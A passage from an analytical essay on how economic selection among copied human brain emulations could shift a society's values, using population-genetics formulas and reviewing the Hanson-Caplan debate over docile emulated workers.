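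Later experiments made it much harder to defend moulding by arguing that the first antigen to reach a cell uses up its capacity. In 1964 Edgar Haber unfolded antibody fragments and let them refold with no antigen present. The fragments regained their ability to bind the antigen, so they did not need it as a mould. In 1969 Gordon Ada and Pauline Byrt exposed mouse cells to a highly radioactive antigen, which disabled the cells that bound it. Mice given the treated cells could not respond normally to that antigen, but they could respond to a different one.

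The same two possibilities exist for emulations. If economic pressure worked like Pauling's mould, demand for fearless workers would make any clan fearless, whereas if it worked like Burnet's selection, the demand would make naturally fearless people more numerous. Under selection, if nobody in the pool were fearless, the demand would go unmet, much as Ada and Byrt's mice could not respond once the matching cells were disabled.

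### How many types a pool needs

A system that can only select among existing types has to start with enough of them. In 1979 the theorists Alan Perelson and George Oster estimated how many different antibodies an immune system needs. They treated each antibody as covering a small region in a space of possible shapes, so that it binds any target close enough to its ideal one. If a random antibody binds a random target with probability p, then N independent antibodies will all miss that target with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN).

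Suppose p is one in 100,000. A stock of 100,000 antibodies then misses 37 per cent of targets, while a stock ten times as large misses only about one in 22,000. This also solves the puzzle about synthetic chemicals, because a rabbit does not need an antibody made for the new substance if it has enough different antibodies that one is likely to fit.

The same formula gives the chance that a pool of templates contains nobody with a rare trait. The figures in the table are for templates drawn at random from humanity.

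| People who have the trait | Missing from 1,000 templates | Missing from 10,000 | Missing from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 37% | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

A thousand people chosen at random would almost certainly include several with an outlook that one person in a hundred shares, but probably nobody with an outlook that only one in ten thousand shares.

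Investors would look for high earners to scan and could search the whole world for them, so a one-in-a-million trait that helps at work might be common in the pool. A value that rare would most likely be missing if it had no bearing on earnings. But if an exceptional template happened to hold it, a billion workers could end up holding it too.

A group of templates is more likely to lack a particular combination of values than a particular single value. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions capture what a person cares about, people are evenly split on each, and answers to different questions are unrelated. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a thousand random templates would lack about 38 per cent of them. With twenty questions there are more than a million sets, and a thousand templates could cover at most 0.1 per cent. Real values are somewhat correlated, so many of the missing combinations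 would be rare or odd. But copying cannot supply them, so if the best possible worker would have one template's patience and another's daring, an economy that only copies could not produce that worker.

### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Beans | Antibodies | Emulated workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing types | Pure lines | Cells committed to one antibody | Templates |
| Descendants of one type | Seeds of a line | A clone of cells | A clan |
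| Source of selection | The breeder | The antigen | Employers and investors |
| Basis of selection | Weight | Fit | Earnings |
| Number of types | 19 in Johannsen's test | Many millions | Perhaps a thousand |

The immune system has far more types of cell than an economy of emulations would have types of mind. It also makes new cells throughout life, and antibody genes mutate in cells that an antigen has already selected. A thousand people cannot provide similar coverage, so the immune system's success is no evidence that employers would find a good match for every job. A small pool does make the view's main conclusion more restrictive, since employers have fewer kinds of mind to choose from. The body can replace a type of cell that dies out, but a fixed pool would permanently lose any clan that disappeared without a saved state.

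Inheritance is a more serious problem for the view. Johannsen used racehorses to argue that training does not pass to offspring. Exercise develops a horse's ability, but the breed improves because breeders choose the horses that did best in training. An emulation's training, however, does pass to its copies. If one member of a clan becomes a ruthless negotiator and earns more as a result, an employer who copies that member gets a second ruthless negotiator. Selection within a clan can therefore change its traits, although selection within a line of beans did not.

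The view can still hold if clans keep returning to saved states, as Shulman's superorganisms might. Hanson's scenario partly meets this condition. He expects short-lived spurs to start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three. A spur that becomes ruthless during the day therefore leaves no successors.

Ageing might limit change in a similar way. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible within a few subjective centuries and lose their jobs to younger emulations. If those younger emulations start from the original scan, every career begins with the template's values, and changes cannot build up from one career to the next. But employers would want to avoid repeating years of training, and Hanson expects most workers to be at a peak subjective age of fifty or more. A clan whose template was scanned at twenty would then make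 most of its copies from someone with at least thirty more years of experience. The limits on that clan's values would depend on how much those years had changed the person.

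## The view that choosing among existing people is enough to change a society's values

A third view is that copying cannot create a mind nobody scanned, but this is little reassurance because the person copied could be one of the most unusual people alive. The world's eight billion people include some who want almost no leisure, some who would obey nearly any order, and some who would not mind ceasing to exist at the end of a working day. They have little influence now because they are few, but copies of one of them could become the majority. The main arguments come from Hanson's early work, his dispute with the economist Bryan Caplan, and a review by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

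### The contract lawyer

Hanson showed in his 1994 essay how this could happen in a single trade. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, so the copy will have to start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether a lawyer's wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even start with a loan for its own hardware and pay it off.

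She may also enjoy the company of her copies but dislike competing with them. These considerations determine the lowest expected income at which she would make another copy, and she keeps copying until wages fall to that level. Hanson concludes that if even a few lawyers reason this way, wages in the trade should quickly drop to nearly the lowest that any one of them will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their work, although the trade employs more lawyers than before, and copies of one woman make up a large fraction of the new workforce.

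Suppose 1,000 equally good lawyers each earn 100 units a year, and clients spend 100,000 a year on contracts whatever the price. Of these lawyers, 997 would not stay in the trade or copy themselves for less than 100. The other three would accept as little as 60, 40 and 30 respectively. As these three copy themselves, the wage falls. The first and her copies leave when it drops below 60, and the second and hers leave when it drops below 40. At a wage of 30, clients can afford 3,333 lawyers, all copies of the third. The average minimum wage that lawyers will accept has fallen from about 100 to 30, although no individual lawyer's minimum has changed.

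Hanson adds in a footnote that there must be enough willing lawyers to stop them conspiring to keep wages high. The third woman and her copies could agree to charge 39, just low enough to keep the second woman out. Clients would then hire about 2,560 lawyers instead of 3,333. This cartel would raise the clan's income, but every lawyer hired would still be her copy, so it wouldn't bring back anyone else's values.

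Hanson expects large clans to do worse in trades that need creativity, because their members think alike. He thinks standardised workers in contract law, however, might have an advantage in building a reputation. Lenders could also finance copies of the lawyer to train for another job if it paid more than her minimum plus the cost of learning it. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job if scanning is expensive, or if hardware is cheap enough for the first emulations to run very fast.

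### Caplan's "robot-like" workers

Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, criticised *The Age of Em* on Econlib in June 2016. He noted that Hanson bases his predictions about emulations on how people usually behave, yet expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asked why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve their employers without complaint. If they did, he argued, most of the book's details would be roughly the opposite of what would happen. In another Econlib post (2016), he wrote that the whole analysis "hinges on which people get emulated" and that no standard academic theory answers that.

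Hanson replied to Caplan in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*. He noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries today accept more open ranking and domination at work than most foragers or farmers would have. He thinks we can still understand all these people by analogy with ourselves, so we should also be able to understand emulations that are somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are. However, his examples are whole workforces, and Caplan's objection was about picking individuals from the extreme end of one.

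Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80 per cent of their content wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson recounted using Caplan's notes and got only 63 per cent. He attributed half of that to Caplan treating emulations as literal robots that never disagree with each other and form groups only on command. No living person fits that description, so employers could not get such workers merely by choosing whom to scan. Caplan put his view more mildly, saying he expected a large majority of emulations to have "little human personality".

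The two men later debated in New York. According to Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Hanson said the scans would come from the very best workers, while Caplan said they would come from the most docile.

### Whether owners would want docile slaves

In July 2016 Caplan explained why he expected most emulations to be "effectively slaves". Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Whoever made the first copies would choose which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up. Caplan thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is uncertainty about what they can do, and copying would remove that uncertainty. An owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, record what they achieved, and demand the same of every other copy. Organised rebellion would be unlikely because owners would breed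 emulations for docility, as farmers do with animals.

Caplan explained why information matters in an earlier reply on Econlib (2016). An owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine in ten of them, but one who knows exactly what each worker can do could set demanding quotas without killing many. Caplan also argued that fear can motivate complex work when workers cannot leave, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. That is a single case, and it does not show how fast they would have worked without the threat.

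One of Caplan's readers, Peter McCluskey, doubted that owners would be so well informed. If a human owner checked on workers once a day, ordinary emulations would go three or four of their own years between inspections, as sailors did on the longest voyages of past centuries. Owners could appoint fast emulations as overseers, but McCluskey expected emulated managers to sympathize with their staff much as human managers do.

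Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. He distinguished full control, in which the owner forces specific actions by threatening pain, from arrangements that give slaves some discretion and let them keep part of what they earn. Owners used the looser arrangements more for complex jobs, where motivation matters. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, so he sees little advantage in full control. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called the review too quick and said some of its statements were wrong and others disputable.

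A concession in Hanson's review also supports the view that a few unusual people are enough. He grants that if slavery were legal and even one productive emulation were a slave, its copies could fill every job for which owners wanted slaves. The extent of slavery would therefore depend on how many jobs slaves would do better than free workers. Likewise, if employers want docility, copies of a single skilled and docile person could fill a whole trade, however rare such people are.

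Caplan thinks owners would want docile slaves because they would not have to spend resources scaring them into compliance. Slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson answered that docility could be such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. In that case, owners would have to either put up with rebellions or use extremely docile workers, who Hanson thinks would be worse at creative work and at taking the initiative. Either way, slaves would be at a disadvantage against free workers. Hanson also doubts that docile workers are more productive in most jobs, which is an empirical question.

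Caplan's two main points also weaken each other. If threats worked on almost anyone, owners would have less reason to search for naturally docile people and could copy the most able instead. The workers' lives might be terrible, but their values could remain as varied as those of other talented people. Docility would spread most if threats worked badly or cost a lot to carry out.

### Workers who accept deletion

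In *Book Review*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander illustrates Hanson's economy with a bar where the customers and the bartender are all copies of Elon Musk. Like Hanson, he expects these workers to be unusually relaxed about deletion. He thinks it hardly matters whether they are right to be, because workers who feel this way will volunteer for short jobs that end in deletion and will outcompete the others.

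One of his examples shows that how employers organise work can change which values they need. An employer sends one emulation on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy remembers a life spent almost entirely on holiday, yet 99.9 per cent of the workforce is working at any moment. The employer needs someone whose copies will accept deletion after their only working day. That person doesn't have to love work and might be very fond of leisure.

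Alexander also predicts that employers will go beyond choosing people, suppressing sexual desire and using stimulants until emulations think only about the task in front of them. Hanson disputed this in *Alexander on Age of Em*. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done and that a wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. He added that people who concentrate only on immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who look after their working relationships, which love and sex can help to form.

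Hanson's example of a good worker was Alexander, who has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson thinks an economy of emulations would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is". If so, selection for output would preserve much of what Caplan and Alexander expect it to remove. The argument is strongest for jobs that last for years, because a copy that works for one day on a fixed task has little use for office politics or a marriage, though it may still need breaks.

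### Who would volunteer first

Unless they scan people by force, employers can copy only those who agree to be scanned. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and the first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers. He used this against Caplan, arguing that successful people would not volunteer if they expected slavery. But destructive scanning would also favour people who tolerate risk, because volunteers would be trusting their lives to a new procedure and to the people who will run the copy. If only one successful lawyer in a thousand would agree to that, the first lawyers available for copying would all come from that small group, even if employers would have preferred cautious ones.

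Safer scans might later attract more cautious people, but by then the first clans could be hard to displace. Hanson's 1994 essay lists several advantages that early emulations might have, including more experience, lower costs and a proven record. A taste for risk could therefore remain common long after scanning stopped requiring it.

The effect would be weaker if the first templates did not choose the risk themselves. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies were frozen after legal death in the hope of later revival. They would have much less to lose from a destructive scan than a healthy person. He also expects the most promising young children to be scanned soon after the first adult volunteers. Their parents' attitude to risk might matter more than their own.

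### How rare the required trait is

In January 2015, an online reading group discussion titled *Superintelligence 18* considered Bostrom's suggestion that artificial workers might live much like slaves and that employers might select them for liking it. One participant called it fanciful to select people for their willingness to donate everything to an employer. In a competitive economy with low wages, employers would need people willing to make copies of themselves knowing that the copies would earn little. If a large fraction of people were willing, very little selection would be needed.

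Employers who also want talent must give up more of it when the trait they select for is rarer. About 8,000 people in a world of eight billion have a one-in-a-million talent for law. If one person in three accepts the condition, and acceptance is unrelated to talent, about 2,700 of these lawyers remain available, and employers can still choose almost freely among the best. If only one person in a million accepts, there is about one chance in 125 that any of the 8,000 would. Employers would then have to give up a great deal of talent to get the rare trait, and would do so only if they valued it more than the talent.

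The rarer a condition is, the more it can also change how common other values are. Suppose one person in a thousand holds some unusual belief, so that 3,000 people in a population of three million hold it. If a million people accept the condition, believers can make up at most 0.3 per cent of them. If only three people accept, all three could be believers. In general, a condition that a fraction p of people meet can make any other value at most 1/p times as common.

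| People who hold another value | Highest possible share if 1 in 3 accept the condition | Highest possible share if 1 in 1,000,000 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 100% |

The share of people who hold a value could shift more if the value is already common. Suppose half of all people are religious, and 40 per cent of religious people but only 27 per cent of the others would accept the condition. About a third of people would then accept, and 60 per cent of those would be religious. The table also leaves out the later competition among those who accept. If copies of one person fill a whole trade, as the contract lawyer's do, a value held by 30 per cent of those who accept will be held by everyone in the trade or by no one.

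The reading-group argument and the lawyer example are consistent once wages have fallen to the cost of hardware, the lowest they can go. If a third of good lawyers would make copies at that wage, none can undercut the others, so the best of them gets the work. If only one lawyer would, she gets the work even if she is mediocre, as long as clients prefer her low price to better quality.

Hanson held in 1994 that few productive people would work at subsistence wages. A reader on Overcoming Bias later argued that almost everyone would if survival depended on it, in which case docile workers would gain no advantage by asking for less. Both could be right, because the reader was describing workers who already exist, while the contract lawyer decides before her copy exists and loses only the copy if she refuses. Another member of the reading group thought many people would agree even before the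 copy existed. Egoists who did not identify with their copies might ask for few or no assurances about what happened to the copies.

Starting out rare does little to delay the spread of a trait that helps its holders multiply. A third member of the group imagined that 99 per cent of people make one copy a year and the other 1 per cent make an extra one every ten years. If every copy follows the same habit, the first group doubles each year while the second multiplies by 2.1, and the second becomes the majority after about 94 years. If the second group had started ten thousand times smaller, as one person in a million, it would have needed about 283 years, only three times as long.

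Several common traits can also be rare in combination. An employer might want people who accept low pay, long hours, deletion, a destructive scan and a life without children. If one person in three accepts each of these, and accepting one is unrelated to accepting the others, only one in 243 accepts all five. With thirteen such conditions, only about one in 1.6 million accepts them all. But if the same third of humanity would accept all thirteen, employers could find people who accept them all as easily as people who accept one.

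## How far average values can move when no new variants appear

Calculation can settle part of the disagreement among the three views. If no new variants are added and every copy keeps its template's values, the clans' starting sizes, growth rates and values determine the population's average values at every later date. Biologists and breeders developed the formulas for genes, crops and livestock rather than emulations.

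### The Price equation for faithful copies

Let p be a clan's share of the population and z its score on some value. Let w be its growth factor, the number of copies it will have next round for each copy it has now. The average growth factor, w̄, counts each clan in proportion to its share. The clan's share in the next round is then

p′ = p × w / w̄

A clan keeps its share only if it grows as fast as the average.

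Multiplying each clan's new share by its score and adding up the results gives the new average. Subtracting the old average leaves

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here Δz̄ is the change in the average score, and Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and score, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It equals the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. The covariance is positive if high-scoring clans grow faster and negative if they grow more slowly. If growth is unrelated to score, the covariance is zero and the average score does not change, however strong the competition is.

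The formula also covers yes-or-no values, such as whether a worker would accept deletion. *The Price equation program* (2018) scores one type as 1 and the other as 0, so the average is the first type's share of the population.

George Price published the covariance formula in 1970 and a more general version two years later. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the general version as

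Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

E is an average over the population, and Δz is the difference between a worker's score and the average score of its copies. The added term covers everything except selection. Frank's examples include a lightning strike and a new source of food. For emulations, the term would include training, ageing and tweaks. Suppose selection lowers the average by 0.11 in one round and training raises every worker's score by 0.20. The average then rises by 0.09, and someone who looked only at the total would think selection favoured high scores.

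With faithful copying, Δz is zero and only the covariance term remains. A newly scanned person fits neither term, because Price's method traces every member of the later population to an ancestor in the earlier one. Frank describes an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Peter Godfrey-Smith that adds a separate term for newcomers, which is also zero when the pool of scanned people is fixed.

Some biologists think the equation is close to useless. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield call it a tautology. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win, you must score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology, and called it one himself in 1995, but he thinks rewriting a quantity well can show what it depends on. Both sides are right about emulations. The equation cannot predict whether devout clans will earn more than secular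 ones, but it shows that nothing else about earnings affects the average as long as copies stay faithful.

### Four clans over fifty rounds

Suppose four clans of equal size differ in how much they value leisure, on a scale from 0 to 10. Clan A scores 8 and has a growth factor of 1.00, so it stays the same size. Clan B scores 5 and grows by a factor of 1.05, clan C scores 6 and grows by a factor of 1.10, and clan D scores 3 and grows by a factor of 1.20.

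The average score starts at 5.50, and the average growth factor is 1.0875. The four products of growth and score are 8.00, 5.25, 6.60 and 3.60, which average 5.8625. Subtracting 1.0875 × 5.50 gives a covariance of about −0.119. Dividing by 1.0875 gives a change of −0.109, so the average score falls to 5.39 in one round.

| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Share of D | Average score |
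|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.50 |
| 1 | 23.0% | 24.1% | 25.3% | 27.6% | 5.39 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 14.3% | 22.7% | 54.2% | 4.41 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 5.4% | 13.8% | 78.7% | 3.63 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 98.6% | 3.04 |

Clan C gains share for the first three rounds. It then loses share, even though it grows as fast as before, because the spread of clan D has pushed the average growth factor above clan C's 1.10. A clan that grows faster than most of the original pool, but not the fastest, gains share only while the fastest-growing clan is still small.

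The average approaches 3 and never goes below it, just as the average in the two-clan economy never passed 80. The size of clan D's advantage affects how fast the average falls but not its limit. If D grew by 1.11 instead of 1.20, the average would still be 4.21 after fifty rounds, but it would eventually approach 3.

### Why the first round is a poor guide to the fiftieth

If the average kept falling by 0.109 each round, as it did in the first, it would drop below 3 in the twenty-third round and reach about 0.04 after fifty. The population would then want almost no leisure, even though all four people it descended from wanted some.

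The covariance shrinks as selection proceeds, so it is a mistake to treat it as a constant. Selection works on differences between clans and removes them by making one clan more common. In the example, the variance of the scores, a standard measure of their spread, falls from 3.25 to about half that after twenty rounds and to less than 4 per cent of it after fifty. The spread of growth factors shrinks at a similar pace. The average therefore falls by only 0.05 in the twenty-first round and by less than 0.004 in the fifty-first.

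An average can first move in one direction and later reverse. Without clan D, the other three clans would start with an average leisure value of 6.33. As clan A shrinks, the average falls to about 5.90 by round 32. Over the next thirty rounds it rises towards 6, because clan C keeps replacing clan B, which values leisure less.

Several works on the Price equation warn against using it to project forward. According to *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013), repeating the calculation requires the full distribution of the trait, not just averages. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* likewise argues that the covariance predicts only the immediate response. Frank adds that the missing information has to come from assumptions about the particular case. The four-clan example can run for fifty rounds because it lists every clan's share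 and holds every growth factor constant.

Some common assumptions hide the limit. If scores follow a bell curve and each extra point multiplies a worker's growth factor by the same amount, the whole curve shifts by the same distance every round and keeps its width, so the average moves in a straight line forever. This happens because a mathematical bell curve has no end, so a few individuals always lie further out and can multiply. A pool of a thousand people has a most extreme member, even if its scores look like a bell curve. The straight line can be a good forecast for a while, but it fails once that member's clan makes up much of the population.

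### What a copy inherits

Plant and animal breeders usually work with a shorter formula, R = h²S. Suppose a farmer measures a trait in a herd and picks the parents of the next generation. The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen animals minus the average of the whole herd. The response, R, is the change in the herd's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the variation among animals that comes from genes whose effects add up, which parents pass on reliably.

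For organisms that reproduce without sex, Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, give the corresponding formula as

R = H²S

H² is broad-sense heritability, which includes the effects of all genetic differences. For emulations, the equivalent is the copied share of variance, the fraction of the differences among workers that a new copy inherits.

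Frank derives the breeder's equation from Price's, and the same steps work for copies. Each worker's measured score is the sum of a part g that a new copy inherits and a part e that it doesn't, such as the effect of the worker's mood on the day of the survey. Both parts contribute to S, but only g reaches the next round. If a worker's number of copies rises linearly with its score, and g and e are unrelated, the fraction of S that survives is H², the variance of g divided by the variance of the whole score. For example, if all candidates average 50, the chosen workers average 60, and H² is 0.8, the new copies will average 58.

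Copies inherit the effects of their template's genes, upbringing and personal experience. If a template became cautious because her family went bankrupt when she was nine, every copy of her will be cautious too, and will remember the bankruptcy. Twin studies estimate how much of the variation among people comes from their genes, and they count upbringing and experience as separate causes, so their estimates of H² don't apply to emulations.

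The difference can be large. The table uses invented sources of variation in some value, with S at 10 points in each case.

| Source of differences between people | Share of variance | Passes to a child | Passes to a genetic clone raised afresh | Passes to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes whose effects add up | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Particular combinations of genes | 10% | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
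| Upbringing and experience before the scan | 40% | No | No | Yes |
| Passing moods and survey error | 10% | No | No | No |
| Response to selection | | 4 points | 5 points | 9 points |

The table leaves out what parents teach their children. Even so, a reader who applied the 0.4 from a twin study to emulations would predict less than half of the true response.

Biologists face a milder form of the same problem. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of bur oaks, used H² because its data did not include controlled crosses. It treats its predictions as short-term because trees may not pass on the part of H² that depends on combinations of genes. Copying, by contrast, keeps every combination intact. *Stay in shape* examines a New Zealand mud snail that reproduces by cloning. Nobody can isolate the additive part of heredity in such an animal,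 so the study estimates H² from how closely members of a clone resemble each other. Researchers could estimate H² for clans in the same way.

Employers can also raise H² by judging workers on their clan's record, which averages out luck. Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues found a similar effect in yeast that grows in clusters. They made four strains with different cell shapes, which affect how large a cluster grows before it splits. When they simulated populations with many mixtures of these strains, cluster size was more heritable than cell shape in nearly all of them, because chance differences between cells average out within a cluster.

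Suppose luck causes as much variation in workers' weekly output as differences between templates do. H² is then 0.5 for an employer who judges workers one at a time, but 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, for one who compares clans by the average output of a hundred copies. Little of the selection between clans would therefore be wasted on differences due to luck, unlike in Johannsen's selection of single beans.

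Like the covariance, H² is not constant. Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues note that it describes one trait in one population at one time, and that its value changes whenever selection acts. Once only one type remains, H² has no meaning because no inherited differences remain.

### A selection experiment on cloned water fleas

Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012, *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*) selected among existing clones, as employers would. *Daphnia pulicaria* is a water flea that can reproduce with or without sex. The researchers collected 600 females from each of four lakes in Michigan and started a clonal line from each female in the laboratory. They measured body length at maturity in 184 to 395 clones from each lake, and kept roughly thirty of the largest and thirty of the smallest. Then they raised new animals from the chosen clones and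 measured those.

In Bristol Lake the average length was 1.680 millimetres. The clones chosen for large size averaged 2.013 at the first measurement, a selection differential of 0.333. Their relatives in the next batch averaged only 1.864, a response of 0.185, so a little over half of the apparent advantage was real (H² was about 0.55). Across the four lakes and both directions of selection, H² ranged from 0.30 to 0.85. It varied this much for one trait in one species under the same laboratory conditions, so a single value of H² for "human values" would be of little use.

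The researchers next reduced each group to its ten largest or ten smallest clones. The selection differentials were about a quarter as large as in the first round, and in six of eight cases the average moved in the opposite direction to selection. Dudycha and colleagues conclude that the first round had already captured most of the available variation. The surviving clones were probably so alike that this second round mostly selected those whose measurements were extreme by chance.

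Selection on length also changed other traits. In Bristol Lake, females from the large clones produced an average of 49 offspring in their first four clutches, against 20 for the small clones. In Warner Lake the figures were 40 and 28. Growth before maturity, however, did not clearly change in any lake. The researchers found that several of these side effects were stronger in the two lakes where the fleas reproduce sexually more often. They suggest that sex assembles advantageous combinations of genes, which cloning then spreads. An economy that only copies people would have no equivalent of sex to assemble new combinations.

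### Limits set by the pool

The updating rule changes only the templates' shares of the population, so the population's average is always a weighted average of the templates' scores. For any single value, that average must lie between the lowest and highest scores in the pool, whatever the growth factors are and however they change. A war, a tax on ruthless clans or a lottery for the right to be copied could move the average, but only within that range.

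With more than one value, some combinations of averages are impossible even when each average is within its own range. Suppose the four clans also have scores for concern about strangers, with 2 for A, 7 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D. The average for leisure can be anything from 3 to 8, and the average for concern can be anything from 2 to 7. But no mixture of the clans averages both 8 for leisure and 7 for concern, because an average of 8 for leisure requires a population made up entirely of clan A, which scores 2 for concern.

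The averages can reach any point in the convex hull of the templates' scores, and no point outside it. For two values, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins, one marking each template's scores on a sheet of paper. Clan C's pin lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and D, so losing C would leave every average still reachable, but losing any other clan would put some averages out of reach.

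The number of templates also limits how the averages can move. Shares must add up to 100 per cent, so with N templates, choosing N − 1 of the shares fixes the last one. The averages can therefore move in at most N − 1 independent directions, however many values are measured. With two clans there is only one direction. If clan A scores 80 for love of work and 10 for thrift, and clan B scores 40 and 30, then each rise of 4 points in the average love of work comes with a fall of 2 points in thrift, and no policy on copying could raise both. A thousand templates allow up to 999 directions, but a person's attitudes to particular foods, songs, relatives and gods could easily exceed that number. The averages for many of these attitudes would then have to move together, only because the same few people hold them.

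### How far out the best of a thousand lies

The range of the pool depends on its size. If output follows a bell curve, statisticians can calculate how many standard deviations above average the best of N randomly chosen people is expected to be. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.

| Number of templates | Average position of the best one | Expected shift in a value if ρ = 0.2 | Expected shift if ρ = 0.5 |
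|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

The gains from adding templates shrink as the pool grows. Going from ten templates to a hundred adds almost one standard deviation, while going from a thousand to ten thousand adds about 0.6. If the curve kept its shape at the extremes, the best of all eight billion people would be about 6.4 standard deviations above average, only twice as far as the best of a thousand.

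*Phenotyping and Plant Breeding* gives a form of the breeder's equation that applies to these figures. The response equals the trait's standard deviation times its heritability (H²) times the intensity of selection, which is S measured in standard deviations. If employers judge clans by long records, H² is close to 1. If a single clan then wins all the work, the intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the best template exceeds the average, and average output rises by that amount.

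### Values that come along with output

Employers select for output, so the average of a value shifts only to the extent that the value is correlated with output. This correlation, ρ, ranges from −1 to 1. If the relationship is linear, people who are 3.24 standard deviations above average in output will on average be 3.24ρ standard deviations above average in the value. With a thousand templates and ρ = 0.2, this gives the 0.65 in the table. The size of ρ for any particular value has to be measured.

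The ρ in this calculation is the true correlation across the templates, without survey error. A noisy questionnaire makes that correlation look weaker than it is, but it doesn't reduce the actual shift in values, because employers select on output and never see the questionnaire.

If one clan takes over, the actual shift could be far from the expected 0.65. With a correlation of 0.2, output accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the value, so the winner's score is nearly as variable as anyone's, with a standard deviation of about 0.98. In roughly one case out of four, the winner would score below the original average on a value that goes with higher output, and the population's average would fall. It could also rise by two standard deviations. Rerunning the history with a different thousand people might therefore produce a civilisation with very different values under the same economic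 pressure.

The calculation assumes that the thousand templates are a random sample of humanity, which investors would try hard to avoid. If they instead scanned the thousand most productive of the world's eight billion people, the group's output would average about 5.3 standard deviations above humanity's on the same bell curve. With ρ at 0.2, its average on the value would be about 1.07 standard deviations from humanity's before anyone made a copy. Because this figure averages a thousand people, chance would hardly affect it. Later competition to find the best clan would add only about 0.2 standard deviations to the expected shift, but the result would again depend on one person's values, with all the uncertainty that involves.

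Most of the predictable change in this case comes from the choice of whom to scan, while competition afterwards causes most of the unpredictable change. The arithmetic gives some support to Caplan's complaint that everything depends on who gets emulated. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because nobody knows whether a bell curve or a straight-line relationship holds so far from the average.

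### Several winners in several kinds of job

In the four-clan example, clan D takes over because it grows fastest in every kind of work and its growth never slows. A real economy has different kinds of work, with limited demand for each. Once clan D has filled the jobs it does best, extra copies have to take work that another clan does better or accept lower pay in their own trade, so their growth factor falls.

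Suppose clan D is best at programming, A at counselling and C at law, and these trades make up 60, 25 and 15 per cent of all jobs. B is second best at all three. If each trade goes entirely to its best clan, the average score for leisure settles at 0.60 × 3 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.15 × 6 = 4.7, compared with 3 under a single winner. Clan B disappears, even though its members might have been the best all-round workers in the pool.

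The Price equation gives zero change at this point, but for a different reason than when only one clan is left. Three clans with different values remain, but wages have adjusted until all of them grow at the same rate, so growth is no longer correlated with any value. The average can start moving again whenever demand shifts from one trade to another, for example if people want fewer programmers and more counsellors, even if no clan becomes better or worse at its job.

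Having many winners makes the outcome easier to predict. Suppose several equally large trades each reward a different ability, and each ability correlates at 0.2 with a given value. With a thousand random templates, the expected shift is still 0.65, but chance differences between the winners tend to cancel out.

| Equal-sized trades with separate winners | Expected shift | Typical deviation from it | Chance of moving the other way |
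|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.10 | Almost none |

Hanson estimates that a thousand clans would earn most of the wages. If their shares are roughly equal, the shift in average values should therefore be fairly predictable. If the same general talent led to success in many trades, one clan could hold a hundred kinds of job, and chance would affect the shift more.

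A value can also help in some jobs and hurt in others. Suppose ρ is 0.2 in half the jobs and −0.2 in the other half. The expected gap between the two halves of the workforce would then be about 1.3 standard deviations, while the average for the whole population would not change. A negotiator's clan might be more combative than most people and a nurse's clan gentler, and neither would displace the other as long as customers kept paying for both.

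### Bringing back a lost clan

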